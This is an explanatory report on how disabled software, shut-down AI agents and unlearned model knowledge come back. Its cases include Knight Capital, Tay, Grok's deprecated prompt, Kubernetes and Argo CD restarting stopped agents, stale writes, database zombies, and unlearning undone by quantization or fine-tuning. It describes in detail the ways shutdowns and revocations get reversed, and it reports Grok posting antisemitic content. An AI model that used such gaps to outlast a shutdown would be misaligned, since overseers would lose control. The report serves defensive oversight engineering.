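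The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to stock exchanges. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where other software could still call it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without retesting Power Peg. The change left Power Peg with no way of stopping, which Knight didn't notice because it no longer used the function.

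In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its *feature flag*, a setting that determines which code runs. If an order arrived with the flag set to "yes", a server that still had the old code would run Power Peg instead of the new function. Reusing the flag was therefore safe only if every server had the new code. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

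Reusing the flag was dangerous for the same reason as reusing the Hugging Face names. Knight had given an old name a new meaning, and one computer still applied the old meaning.

On 1 August seven servers processed the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter to stop it when an order was filled. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought them in lots of 100, it kept buying after the tenth lot. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

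In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight's staff made it worse with a *rollback*, a return to an earlier version that is often a sensible response to a faulty update. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so these servers began running Power Peg too.

| Stage | Servers with the new code | Servers with only the old code | Flag on the new orders | Servers running Power Peg |
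|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 27 July | 0 | 8 | not in use | 0 |
| Market opening, 1 August | 7 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| After the rollback | 0 | 8 | yes | 8 |

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades. By mistake, it ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of others. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of trading.

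Knight had received warnings before the market opened. From 8:01 am, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares were piling up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the router. According to the SEC, Knight lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

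### Tay's return during testing

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test after the market reopened. Tay, an experimental Microsoft chatbot, talked with people on Twitter and learned from what they wrote. Users taught it to repeat racist and sexist abuse. Microsoft took it offline on 24 March 2016, but a test later brought it back.

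Shortly after midnight Pacific time on 30 March, Tay began posting again. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*, reports that it tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of its more than 200,000 followers. An observer quoted in The Loop's *Microsoft's troubled AI chatbot briefly hacked this morning, then shut down* (2016) counted over 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, which is nearly five a second.

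Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* suggests that the repeated message was probably an automatic reply to anyone who wrote to Tay too often, and that Tay may have sent it to itself, triggering the same reply again.

Microsoft told reporters that Tay was still offline for adjustments, and that during testing "she was inadvertently activated on Twitter for a brief period of time" (Reuters report in The Star, *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter*, 2016). If so, the shutdown was reversed by mistake. The statement is the only direct evidence that a test was responsible, and Microsoft didn't describe the test or explain which setting or person had connected it to the live account.

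Microsoft's explanation is more plausible than that of the observer quoted by The Loop, who thought someone had hacked the account because the new tweets looked so different from the old ones. A version of Tay under repair could well produce different tweets, and an intruder would have had little reason to post an automatic reply thousands of times. *TayTweets* (Bolton, 2016) reports that the account also became public again that morning, so more than one setting may have changed.

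Microsoft was still working on Tay, so it had a reason not to delete the program. It could have revoked the credential Tay's software used to post on Twitter and tested the program with a separate account. A testing mistake would then have stayed out of public view unless somebody had also restored the credential.

### Grok's deprecated instructions

In July 2025, old text rather than an old program came back into use in Grok, xAI's chatbot. People on the social network X can ask Grok to reply by typing "@grok" in a post. The software around the language model supplies a *system prompt*, a set of instructions on how to respond. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated part of this software but didn't change the language model itself.

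In a statement reproduced on the web page *Groks instructies*, xAI said the update unexpectedly added *deprecated* instructions to those Grok was already using. Deprecated code or text is material that developers no longer want anyone to use but may not have removed. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that Grok then praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories.

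To find the cause, xAI ran *ablations*, experiments in which researchers remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. It blamed three instructions: that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should understand a post's tone and reflect it in the reply, and that it should answer like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these together led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its other values and to echo hate speech from earlier posts in a thread.

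xAI noticed the offensive replies on the morning of 8 July and switched off the @grok function at about 3:13 pm, some 16 hours after the update. Grok had therefore stayed online for at least three hours after xAI knew something was wrong. Like Knight's staff, xAI's began investigating while the system was still running.

xAI later deleted the added instructions, removed the deprecated code and restructured the system. Removing both the text and the code was sensible. If xAI had deleted only the text, the old code could have added whatever somebody later stored in the same place. If it had removed only the code, a different program could have picked up the old text.

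Outsiders can't check most of the statement's claims. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* and Willison (2025) quote matching passages from it, which confirms only its wording.

The abuse may instead have come from a change that xAI deliberately made to Grok's published system prompt over the 4 July weekend. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that the new version told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". It also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. If this change caused the abuse, xAI had made a bad decision, and nothing switched off had come back.

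The timing of Grok's posts could help distinguish the two explanations. The deprecated instructions could not have caused any antisemitic replies posted before 11 pm on 7 July. If such replies began only afterwards, xAI's account would be more convincing, but the published change might still have contributed. xAI could test this by running Grok on the same threads with each set of instructions separately and then with both, and publishing the results.

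The historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok into its offensive posts. He called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist, antisemitic posts*. His objection concerns how much Grok was echoing other people, and xAI could be wrong about that but still right that an update had brought back old instructions.

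xAI had tightened control of Grok's prompt only two months earlier. On 14 May 2025 somebody changed the prompt without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, xAI promised to stop employees from changing prompts without proper review, and it began publishing the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. If xAI's account of July is right, a review of edits to the prompt could easily have missed the fault, because the change was to other software that added text to the prompt. Members of the public reading the prompt on GitHub could have missed it for the same reason.

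### What came back in Grok 4

xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, in the same week. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that its system prompt contained the permission to be politically incorrect that xAI had removed from the prompt of its predecessor, Grok 3. xAI may have wanted this instruction in the new model, or it may have copied an older prompt without noticing. Either way, removing the instruction from one model's prompt didn't remove it from the next one's.

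The July posts also affected Grok 4 through the web, because deleting the deprecated instructions did not remove what people had already written about their effects. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet because it didn't have one, and sometimes found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and notes that the company added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of earlier versions.

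Not every later Grok failure came from switched-off software coming back. *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (International Business Times UK, 2026) covers an August 2026 incident attributed to prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an outside source as instructions.

### Hiding, disabling, disconnecting and deleting

A company can take a function out of use in several ways, and each leaves something behind that a later change can reactivate.

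| Measure | What stays in place | What can reactivate the function |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding it by removing a button or menu entry | The whole function, still able to answer requests | A request from an older app or another program |
| Disabling it with a flag or other setting | The code and often its credentials | Someone changes or reuses the flag, or a person or an automatic controller restores old settings |
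| Disconnecting it by withdrawing a credential or closing a network route | Code that works but can't reach anything outside | Someone issues a new credential, reopens the route or connects a test to the live service |
| Deleting it from every server | Copies in backups and earlier versions | A rollback, a restored backup or a server that the deletion missed |

Hiding a function only makes it harder to find. Marking it deprecated may do even less, because the label is only a notice to developers, and the code still runs if something calls it. xAI hasn't said whether a flag was also supposed to keep its old instructions out of use.

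Disabling a function is quick and easy to reverse, so it is useful in an emergency or while engineers repair a fault. But the function stays off only as long as everyone who changes the surrounding software leaves the flag alone or knows what it does. This gets less likely over time. Knight reused its flag nine years after abandoning Power Peg.

A function can also become more dangerous while it is switched off. Power Peg could stop by itself when Knight disabled it in 2003, but not after the 2005 change. Engineers who assume an old function will behave as it used to may underestimate the harm from switching it on by accident.

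When software is already causing harm, the best first response is to disconnect it, because that doesn't require finding the fault. Knight could have cut the router off from the exchanges, and xAI could have withdrawn Grok's permission to post, while engineers looked for the cause. Disconnecting also stops legitimate work. A broker that disconnects its router can't fill its customers' other orders, so someone needs the authority to accept that disruption quickly.

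Deleting old code protects against a reused flag, but engineers may be reluctant to delete code that other programs still use. They may also want to keep the previous version in case an update fails, and at Knight that was the version that contained Power Peg.

Knight could have avoided that problem by making the change in two updates. The first would have removed Power Peg from every server, and the second would have added the new function a few weeks later. If the second update had failed, rolling it back would have returned the servers to a version without Power Peg.

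A new flag would have helped even if Knight had kept the old code. The eighth server would have received a setting that its software didn't use, and might have ignored it or rejected the order. A few customers' orders might have failed, but the flag would not have started Power Peg.

### Tests that would have caught the faults

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of Knight's installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the losses. A program could do this check by comparing the software version on each of the eight servers with the approved one.

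Sending test orders through the router would also have worked if they had reached all eight servers. If each order had gone to a random server, ten orders would have had a 26% chance of all missing the faulty one ((7/8)¹⁰). Sending one order to each server would have guaranteed reaching it. The test would have needed to compare the number of shares sent to the market with the number ordered, because a server running Power Peg would otherwise have appeared to be trading normally.

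Neither check would have revealed the danger of the rollback if all eight servers had received the new code. Knight would have had to rehearse the rollback on a test system while sending it orders with the flag set to "yes". Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter seven years before the failure.

It is harder to tell which test would have prevented Tay's return, because Microsoft disclosed so little. If test software had access to the live Twitter account, Microsoft could have caught the fault by trying to post a harmless message from the test system and checking whether Twitter refused it. Testing Tay for racist language would not have helped, since even a polite version would have been online without permission. If the hacking theory is right, checking the test system would have made no difference.

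xAI says that it already tested Grok before releasing changes, including how the system prompt worked with different kinds of X users. The July update either bypassed those tests or passed them. US lawmakers asked xAI about its testing before release in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), with answers due by 11 August 2025. A full answer would show whether an update to the surrounding software counted as a change to Grok and so had to go through the tests.

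After the incident, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the offensive replies and confirmed the problem was gone. Running these threads before every release would probably catch the same instructions if they came back, but other old instructions might cause harm in conversations nobody had thought to simulate. The SEC criticised Knight for a similarly narrow approach after earlier incidents, when it changed only what was needed to stop the exact problem from recurring. xAI's response was broader than Knight's because it also restructured the system and added monitoring and pre-release checks.

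A more direct test would compare the complete text that reaches the language model with the text xAI has approved, ignoring parts that change with every request, such as the user's post. Any other unexpected line would block the release, and nobody would have to predict what it might make Grok write. If xAI had run this test on the updated software, it would have caught the deprecated instructions, but not the change xAI made to the published prompt over the 4 July weekend, which the company had approved.

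## Automation that undoes a manual shutdown

At Knight and xAI, code that had been out of use became active again after somebody updated the software around it. A program can also come back without anyone changing anything, because another program is set up to keep it running. That second program usually cannot distinguish a deliberate shutdown from a crash, so it restarts the first program in either case.

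Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs across a group of computers (a *cluster*), depends on this kind of correction. Kubernetes' *Controllers* explains it with a thermostat. The set temperature is the desired state, the room's temperature is the current state, and the thermostat switches the heating on or off to close the gap. A Kubernetes *controller* runs the same loop indefinitely, reading the desired state from a stored record, checking what is running, and starting or stopping programs until the two match. If the record specifies three copies of a program and a computer running one of them fails, the controller starts a replacement without anyone having to intervene.

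The controller treats a manual shutdown the same way, because the record still specifies three copies and fewer are running. To keep the program off, an operator has to change the right record, which may not be obvious because Kubernetes uses many controllers and one controller's output is often another's desired state.

### Reddit, 11 August 2016

Reddit, the discussion site, went down for about an hour and a half because a program restarted after staff had stopped it. The program, an *autoscaler*, added servers when traffic rose, removed them when traffic fell and replaced any that failed. It identified healthy servers using ZooKeeper, a separate system in which every working server registered itself.

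*The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*, a talk by Williams, the head of Reddit's infrastructure team, describes the plan for moving ZooKeeper to new machines. Staff would start the new ZooKeeper, stop the autoscaler, redirect all the servers and then the autoscaler to the new ZooKeeper, and restart the autoscaler. The autoscaler had to stay off until it was redirected because it still consulted the old ZooKeeper, where redirected servers no longer appeared.

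Staff had redirected about a third of the servers when Puppet, a tool that keeps machines configured as specified, ran its half-hourly check of the autoscaler's machine. Puppet restarted the autoscaler, which terminated the redirected servers because they were missing from the old ZooKeeper. It terminated hundreds of servers, according to slides from the talk (QCon, 2017). This took 16 seconds, according to Reddit's post about the outage, quoted in byu-se's *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*.

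Replacing the servers was fairly easy, but some had held cached data, and their replacements started empty. Requests the caches would have handled went to the databases instead, and the site stayed slow for another hour and a half. The Register (2016) reported that staff had switched off ZooKeeper and that the package management system had switched it back on. According to Reddit, the service switched off and back on was the autoscaler, not ZooKeeper.

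With a check every 30 minutes, a manual stop made at a random moment lasts 15 minutes on average. A migration longer than half an hour was certain to run into a check, but a ten-minute one would have had a one in three chance, so the same procedure could have worked several times in rehearsal.

Williams says that an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script would have prevented the outage, because the script would have ended as soon as Puppet started it. That is a good second safeguard, but it would fail if Puppet also managed the script and restored the original text. Setting the autoscaler to off in Puppet's own configuration would have removed the cause.

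Reddit also designed its next autoscaler to refuse to act on too many servers at once. Such a limit would have contained the damage in 2016, but it offers little protection against an unwanted restart of a single AI agent, because that is a small change.

### Stopping an agent that Argo CD manages

Suppose the travel agency from the earlier example runs three identical copies of its assistant on Kubernetes. It uses Argo CD, a tool that makes a cluster match a set of files. The files are stored in Git, which keeps every version of them, and one sets the number of copies to three. An operator notices that the assistant is sending itineraries to the wrong clients and sets the number of running copies to zero.

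Kubernetes stops all three. *Automated Sync Policy* describes the Argo CD settings that determine what happens next. The table assumes that automatic sync, which applies new versions of the files automatically, is on unless the operator turns it off. *Self-healing*, an extra setting that is off by default, makes Argo CD also reverse changes to the live cluster.

| What the operator changes | What happens to the assistant |
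|---|---|
| The live count to zero, with self-healing on | Argo CD restores three copies, by default after about 5 seconds |
| The live count to zero, with self-healing off | It stays off until someone commits another change to the application's files |
| Automatic sync off, then the live count to zero | It stays off until someone syncs by hand or turns automatic sync back on |
| The assistant's file, by deleting it from Git | It keeps running, because Argo CD doesn't delete programs by default |
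| The count in Git to zero | Argo CD stops it and keeps it off until someone changes the file |

The second row is the most deceptive because the assistant can stay off for a week, then come back on when a colleague corrects a spelling mistake in another setting and the whole file is applied again. Someone who knows that Git holds the desired state might naturally delete the file to stop the program, but Argo CD leaves the program running so that an accidental deletion doesn't take down a service. It removes the program only if someone has turned on *pruning* or asks for the removal by hand.

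The operator therefore has to set the count in Git to zero. Argo CD's self-healing will then reverse a colleague's attempt to restart the assistant by hand. By default, Argo CD can take up to three minutes to detect a new version of a file, so in an emergency the operator should commit the change and then start a sync by hand.

A company with dozens of similar applications can have Argo CD generate them from a template called an ApplicationSet. If an operator turns off automatic sync for one of these applications, the controller that manages the template resets the application to match the template. The operator has to change the template or, as Argo CD's *Controlling if/when the ApplicationSet controller modifies Application resources* explains, add a rule that makes the controller ignore that setting.

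Such an exemption can fail when the exempted setting is part of a list, because a change to any other item makes the controller replace the whole list. An operator who has held an agent to an older, safer version of its instructions could lose that protection when someone updates another item in the list.

Argo CD also stops processing an application if someone adds a "skip-reconcile" label to it. According to Argo CD's *Skip Application Reconcile*, this feature is experimental and generally not recommended for pausing applications. The application's displayed status stops updating, so a colleague may see an assistant listed as healthy after it has stopped.

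### When zero copies can mean two things

Many companies leave the number of copies out of Git so that Kubernetes' own autoscaler can adjust it to the workload. Red Hat's *Failure creating minimum HPA replicas via Argo CD in RHOCP 4* describes a cluster where both Git and the autoscaler set the number. The autoscaler's minimum was two copies, but Argo CD's self-healing kept resetting the number to one, so the cluster endlessly created and terminated the extra copy.

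Leaving the count out of Git ends that conflict, but then the file can't keep a stopped agent off. If someone deletes the agent's entry in the cluster and Argo CD recreates it, Kubernetes sets the missing count to its default of one. Removing an existing count from the file can have the same effect. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* warns that this can briefly reduce a busy program to one copy. The same default would restart an agent that an operator had reduced to zero copies.

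The Kubernetes autoscaler used to leave a manual shutdown in place. It could not reduce a program to zero running copies, so a count of zero meant that somebody had set it, and the autoscaler stopped adjusting the program until somebody raised the count. Since version 1.37, the autoscaler can by default reduce a program to zero if the company sets the minimum to zero (Kubernetes, 2026). This saves money on programs that occupy expensive AI chips while they wait for work. But a count of zero could now mean either that an operator had stopped the program or that it had no work to do.

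Kubernetes' *KEP-2021*, the design document for autoscaling to zero, keeps the autoscaler from undoing a manual shutdown by storing a condition called ScaledToZero. The autoscaler sets the condition to true when it reduces a program to zero running copies, and it later restarts only programs with that condition. If an operator sets a running program to zero, the condition is absent and the program stays off.

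Under that rule, a shutdown can fail if the agent is already idle. For example, the autoscaler may have reduced the assistant to zero copies because its queue was empty. When the operator then sets the count to zero, nothing changes. The condition still shows that the autoscaler made the decision, so when the next task arrives, the autoscaler starts a copy, normally within about 15 seconds of detecting the task. The operator can avoid this by deleting the assistant's autoscaler, in Git as well as in the cluster, before relying on the zero count to keep the assistant off.

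GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, had a similar fault in its own controller. Administrators reduced parts of GitLab to zero copies while they made or restored a backup, and the controller started them again. GitLab's *Don't override Deployment replica counts of zero* changed the controller to leave a count of zero alone. But a program set to zero by accident now also stays off until someone notices. For an agent that can spend money or delete files, staying off by accident is usually less harmful than restarting after a deliberate shutdown.

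### A delayed process at Amazon

A controller can also undo a decision by acting on outdated information. This caused a large outage at AWS on 19 and 20 October 2025. The same sequence of events could restore something that an operator had revoked, although in this case nobody had revoked any access and the fault cut customers off.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes in detail a failure of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address directory. One AWS program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan listing the machines that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently to put the latest plan into the directory.

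An Enactor checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in use. On 19 October one Enactor passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them everywhere. The delayed Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia and replaced the new plan with its old one. At about the same time, the faster Enactor began deleting plans much older than its own, including the one the delayed Enactor had just applied. The address then no longer pointed to any server, and the Enactors could not apply any plan, so engineers had to repair the address by hand.

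New connections to DynamoDB in the region failed from 11:48 pm Pacific time until engineers restored the directory at 2:25 am. Some customers had to wait until 2:40 for old cached directory entries to expire. Problems in services that depended on DynamoDB lasted until the following afternoon. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans.

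The delayed Enactor made a *stale write*, a change based on information that was correct when the program read it but not when the change took effect. AWS had made each update a transaction so that two Enactors working at once couldn't leave a mixture of two plans, but this didn't ensure that the plan being applied was the latest.

### Epochs and fences

A program that has nothing to do with access can reverse a revocation in this way. Suppose a database holds one record for each agent, with the number of copies to run and the memory each copy may use. It also holds an *epoch*, which goes up by one at every revocation. A maintenance program is about to give the travel assistant more memory.

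1. The program reads the assistant's record: three copies, 4 gigabytes, epoch 7. It then stalls.
2. The operator revokes the assistant. In a single step, the database sets the copies to zero and raises the epoch to 8.
3. The maintenance program resumes and sends back the whole record with its one change: three copies, 8 gigabytes, epoch 7.
4. The database compares the epochs. Because 7 is lower than 8, it refuses the write.
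5. The program reads the record again: zero copies, 4 gigabytes, epoch 8.
6. It sends zero copies, 8 gigabytes, epoch 8, and the database accepts. The assistant has its new memory limit and is still off.

The comparison in step 4 is a *fence*. It accepts a write only if

epoch of the write ≥ epoch of the record.

Without the fence, the database would have accepted the write in step 3, and the assistant would have restarted without anyone asking for it. A check by the program in step 1 would not have prevented this, because the epoch was still 7 at that point. AWS's check had the same weakness. The comparison has to happen where the change takes effect, and the database has to compare and write in one indivisible step so that a revocation can't happen between the two.

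The program must also send the epoch that it read at the same time as the record. If it instead fetched the current epoch just before step 3 and attached it to the old contents, the database would accept three copies labelled epoch 8.

Kubernetes gives every stored object a version number that changes with every write, not only at revocations. Kubernetes (2026) announced in April that four of its controllers now use these numbers to avoid acting on old information. Each controller works from a local copy of the cluster's records and takes no action if that copy is older than the controller's own last change. This check is weaker than a fence because it doesn't cover changes made by others, such as an operator's shutdown. A controller that hasn't yet received the shutdown can pass the check and briefly start a program that should be off. It would stop the program again after catching up, but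 an agent might need only a few seconds to send an email.

A fence wouldn't have prevented Reddit's outage either, because Puppet restarted the autoscaler with a new instruction, based on a configuration in which the autoscaler was still set to run. Argo CD would get past the fence in the same way. It would read the assistant's latest record, find zero copies instead of the three specified in Git, and write three with epoch 8. Epochs block only instructions issued before a revocation, so a lasting shutdown also needs a correct desired state to keep automation from issuing new instructions that reverse it.

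The counter also has to survive a database restore. If engineers use a backup made before the revocation, the record returns to three copies and epoch 7, and the fence has no newer epoch to enforce.

### Deletion markers that expire too soon

A database can bring back old data even when nobody restores a backup. Many databases keep the same data on several computers so that one failure doesn't lose it. A *repair* process compares the copies and fills in what is missing. It can restore deleted items because it can't always distinguish them from lost ones.

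*Tombstones*, part of the manual for the widely used database Apache Cassandra, explains the problem using an example with three copies of the data. Suppose Cassandra stores a reporting agent's permission to export customer records on three computers, and an administrator deletes the permission while one of them is offline. The table shows what happens when that computer comes back online and a repair runs.

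| How the database deletes | Computers 1 and 2 | Computer 3 on its return | All three after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| It erases the permission | nothing | permission | permission |
| It adds a deletion marker | permission and marker | permission | permission and marker |
| It adds a marker, which expires and is gone before the repair | nothing | permission | permission |

Cassandra calls the marker a *tombstone* and gives it a timestamp. Queries ignore any value older than the marker, so the permission in the middle row no longer applies. Newer values still count, so someone can grant the permission again, which a deny record that always prevails would prevent.

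Cassandra keeps each marker for ten days by default, because markers kept forever would gradually fill its disks. After ten days, a routine clean-up may remove the marker along with the data it covers. If the offline computer comes back after that clean-up, Cassandra treats its old permission as new data and copies it to the other two computers. Cassandra's developers call such an item a zombie. The reporting agent can then export records again, even though nobody has renewed its permission and the database has worked as designed.

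Ten days may sound like plenty, but the marker has to reach the returning computer before it expires, and in the worst case

time needed = time offline + wait for the next repair + duration of the repair.

If a computer is offline for four days, and repairs start once a week and take a day each, the company may need to keep the marker for 12 days. It could keep markers for two weeks, or it could reduce the 12 days to nine by running repairs every four days. Neither change helps if someone reconnects a computer that has been offline for a month. The company has to erase that computer's data before it rejoins the others.

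Cassandra has a setting that makes it remove a marker only after repairing the data concerned, instead of relying on time alone. This is safer for permissions, which take up little space, but the markers pile up if repairs stop working. *Auto Repair*, in Apache Cassandra's prerelease manual, describes a built-in scheduler that runs repairs without outside tools and records when each computer last had one.

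Testing for this fault is difficult because an expired marker stays in place until the clean-up reaches it. A computer that returns on day 11 may do no harm in a test but bring back a permission the next time. An outdated copy can also bring back a ban after a successful appeal, if the company stores the ban as a database entry and lifts it by deleting the entry.

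## Removed abilities that return when a model is compressed or retrained

Routine engineering can also undo a restriction that a company has trained into a model's weights. A permission or a filter, such as the classifier Anthropic added around Claude Fable 5, instead blocks the request or the answer from outside and leaves the model able to do the task.

A filter works only on the servers that run it, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. If an ability is removed by changing the weights, copies of the changed weights lack it too, but any later change to them may bring it back. Companies often alter weights to make a model cheaper to run or to adapt it to a new job, and in doing so they may restore a removed ability by mistake.

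*Unlearning* tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain material, such as a copyrighted novel, without the expense of training a new model. Engineers adjust the weights to minimise

forgetting loss + α × retention loss.

The first term falls as the model gets worse at reproducing the unwanted material, the second rises as it gets worse at everything else, and α sets the balance between them. *Fine-tuning* trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data, and most unlearning methods are a form of it. *Quantization* compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

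### How rounding erases a change

With fewer bits, a computer can store fewer different values, so it rounds each weight to the nearest one available. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the distance between neighbouring values as

step = largest weight in the group ÷ 2^(N−1),

where N is the number of bits and the largest weight is measured without its sign. In their illustration the largest weight is 200, so the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Real weights are far smaller, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose unlearning raises one weight in this group from 30 to 33.

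| Storage | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 30 | 33 |
| 8-bit | 29.69 | 32.81 |
| 4-bit | 25 | 25 |

At 4 bits, the change that unlearning made to the weight disappears. If the same happens to most weights, the compressed unlearned model is nearly identical to a compressed copy of the original.

Small changes sometimes survive compression. A weight that rises from 36 to 39 crosses the boundary at 37.5, so its 4-bit value goes from 25 to 50. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 3 has a 12% chance (3 ÷ 25) of crossing one. Only a change of at least a full step, 25, is certain to alter the 4-bit value.

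Unlearning tends to change a model's weights only slightly, because engineers train gently to protect the model's other knowledge. Small changes are easier to lose when compression rounds the weights.

### The 2024 experiment and its successors

Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on two collections, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Two only pushed the model away from the unwanted text, while the other four also added a term to protect the rest of its knowledge. The researchers measured how closely each model could continue a passage it was supposed to have forgotten, and how well it answered questions about the material.

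With the four methods designed to protect the knowledge a model should keep, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantization to 8 bits made little difference. One method without this protection appeared to work after 4-bit quantization only because it had ruined the model, which also scored zero on the material it was meant to keep.

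These percentages depend on the baseline. In one Harry Potter test, the original model scored 99.8 for reproducing text and the unlearned model scored 13.0, so 13% remained. After 4-bit compression, the unlearned model scored 75.6. Zhang and colleagues report this as 89% because they compare it with the compressed original, which scored 85.3. Compared with the uncompressed original, it would be 76%, so the text had largely returned by either measure.

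Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report a rise from 13% to 54% on the news articles. Their baseline scores are the same as Zhang and colleagues', so this isn't an independent repeat. As a further explanation, they propose that unlearning leaves the weights in a narrow region where forgetting works, and that rounding pushes them out of it.

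Recovery was much smaller in a separate experiment. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) applied the same six methods to the same two collections, using Llama-2-7B. The table compares scores for reproducing Harry Potter text under one of the protective methods.

| Model | Zhang and colleagues | Abitante and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
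| Original | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Original, 4-bit | 85.3 | 94.8 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Unlearned, 8-bit | 12.4 | 0.0 |
| Unlearned, 4-bit | 75.6 | 0.0 |

Abitante and colleagues present their work as a remedy for the failure that Zhang and colleagues found. But in their own baseline tests, compressing the model to 4 bits raised no score for reproducing or answering questions about forgotten material by more than 1.4 points. In several of those tests the unlearning had barely worked, so there was little to bring back, but that doesn't explain the zeros in the table.

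*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) also gives reason to doubt that removed knowledge always returns. The study tested 20 measures of unlearning, rather than the unlearning methods, on 150 unlearned models, and scores on most measures hardly changed under 4-bit compression. Whether knowledge returns evidently depends on the model, the method and the training settings, so a company can't predict the result from the number of bits alone.

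Most proposed repairs make larger changes to fewer parts of the model. Zhang and colleagues trained only the parts most closely linked to the unwanted material, but trained them harder. With one unlearning method, this cut the 4-bit model's score for reproducing Harry Potter from 17.9 to zero, but its score on general trivia questions also fell to zero. Abitante and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a small set of additional ones, which they merged into the model before compressing it. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates the changes in selected layers and counts how many weights cross a rounding boundary, so engineers can estimate how much of the unlearning will survive compression.

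Some newer methods still work well after compression in their developers' own tests. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its model's score for reproducing news articles rose from 1.1 to 5.8 at 4 bits, still well below the 20.1 of a compressed model that had never trained on those articles. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits. Such protection can also reduce knowledge the model should keep. With one method, Wang and colleagues' repair lowered the 4-bit model's score on questions about news it was supposed to forget from 50.1 to 28.3, but also lowered its score on news it was supposed to retain from 47.7 to 32.8.

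### Harmless training that brings knowledge back

Fine-tuning can restore removed material even if the new training data doesn't contain it, which researchers call *benign relearning*. If a company lets customers fine-tune its model, they could therefore bring the material back by accident. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, found that all of its harmless training sets reversed unlearning to some extent, and that texts closer to the removed subject reversed it more.

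Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, dispute the importance of subject matter. BLUR's training sets differed in size, so some models received more training than others. When Yoon and colleagues gave every model the same number of training steps and recorded its highest recovery during training, most of the advantage of related texts disappeared. In one test, meaningless "lorem ipsum" text worked about as well as text about the forgotten subject.

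The researchers then tested the effect of sentence form separately, using a model trained on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. After making it unlearn ten of them, they trained one copy on other facts about those ten, such as their birthplaces. They trained another copy on questions that asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions. With one unlearning method, the first copy recovered none of the forgotten names, while the second recovered names after only a few updates.

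A company that screens customers' training data only for forbidden subjects could therefore miss the data most likely to restore what it removed. Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the unwanted questions in many ways before unlearning them, which suppressed the recovery in their tests. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) instead trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned one. The new model relearned the removed skills, such as Korean or multiplication, much more slowly.

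Tests of relearning need a control, because further training can also teach a model something new. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) gives the same training to a model that never had the forgotten facts. If only the model that went through unlearning improves, the knowledge was still in its weights. The paper also cites similar failures in image recognition and image generation.

### Leaving the material out from the start

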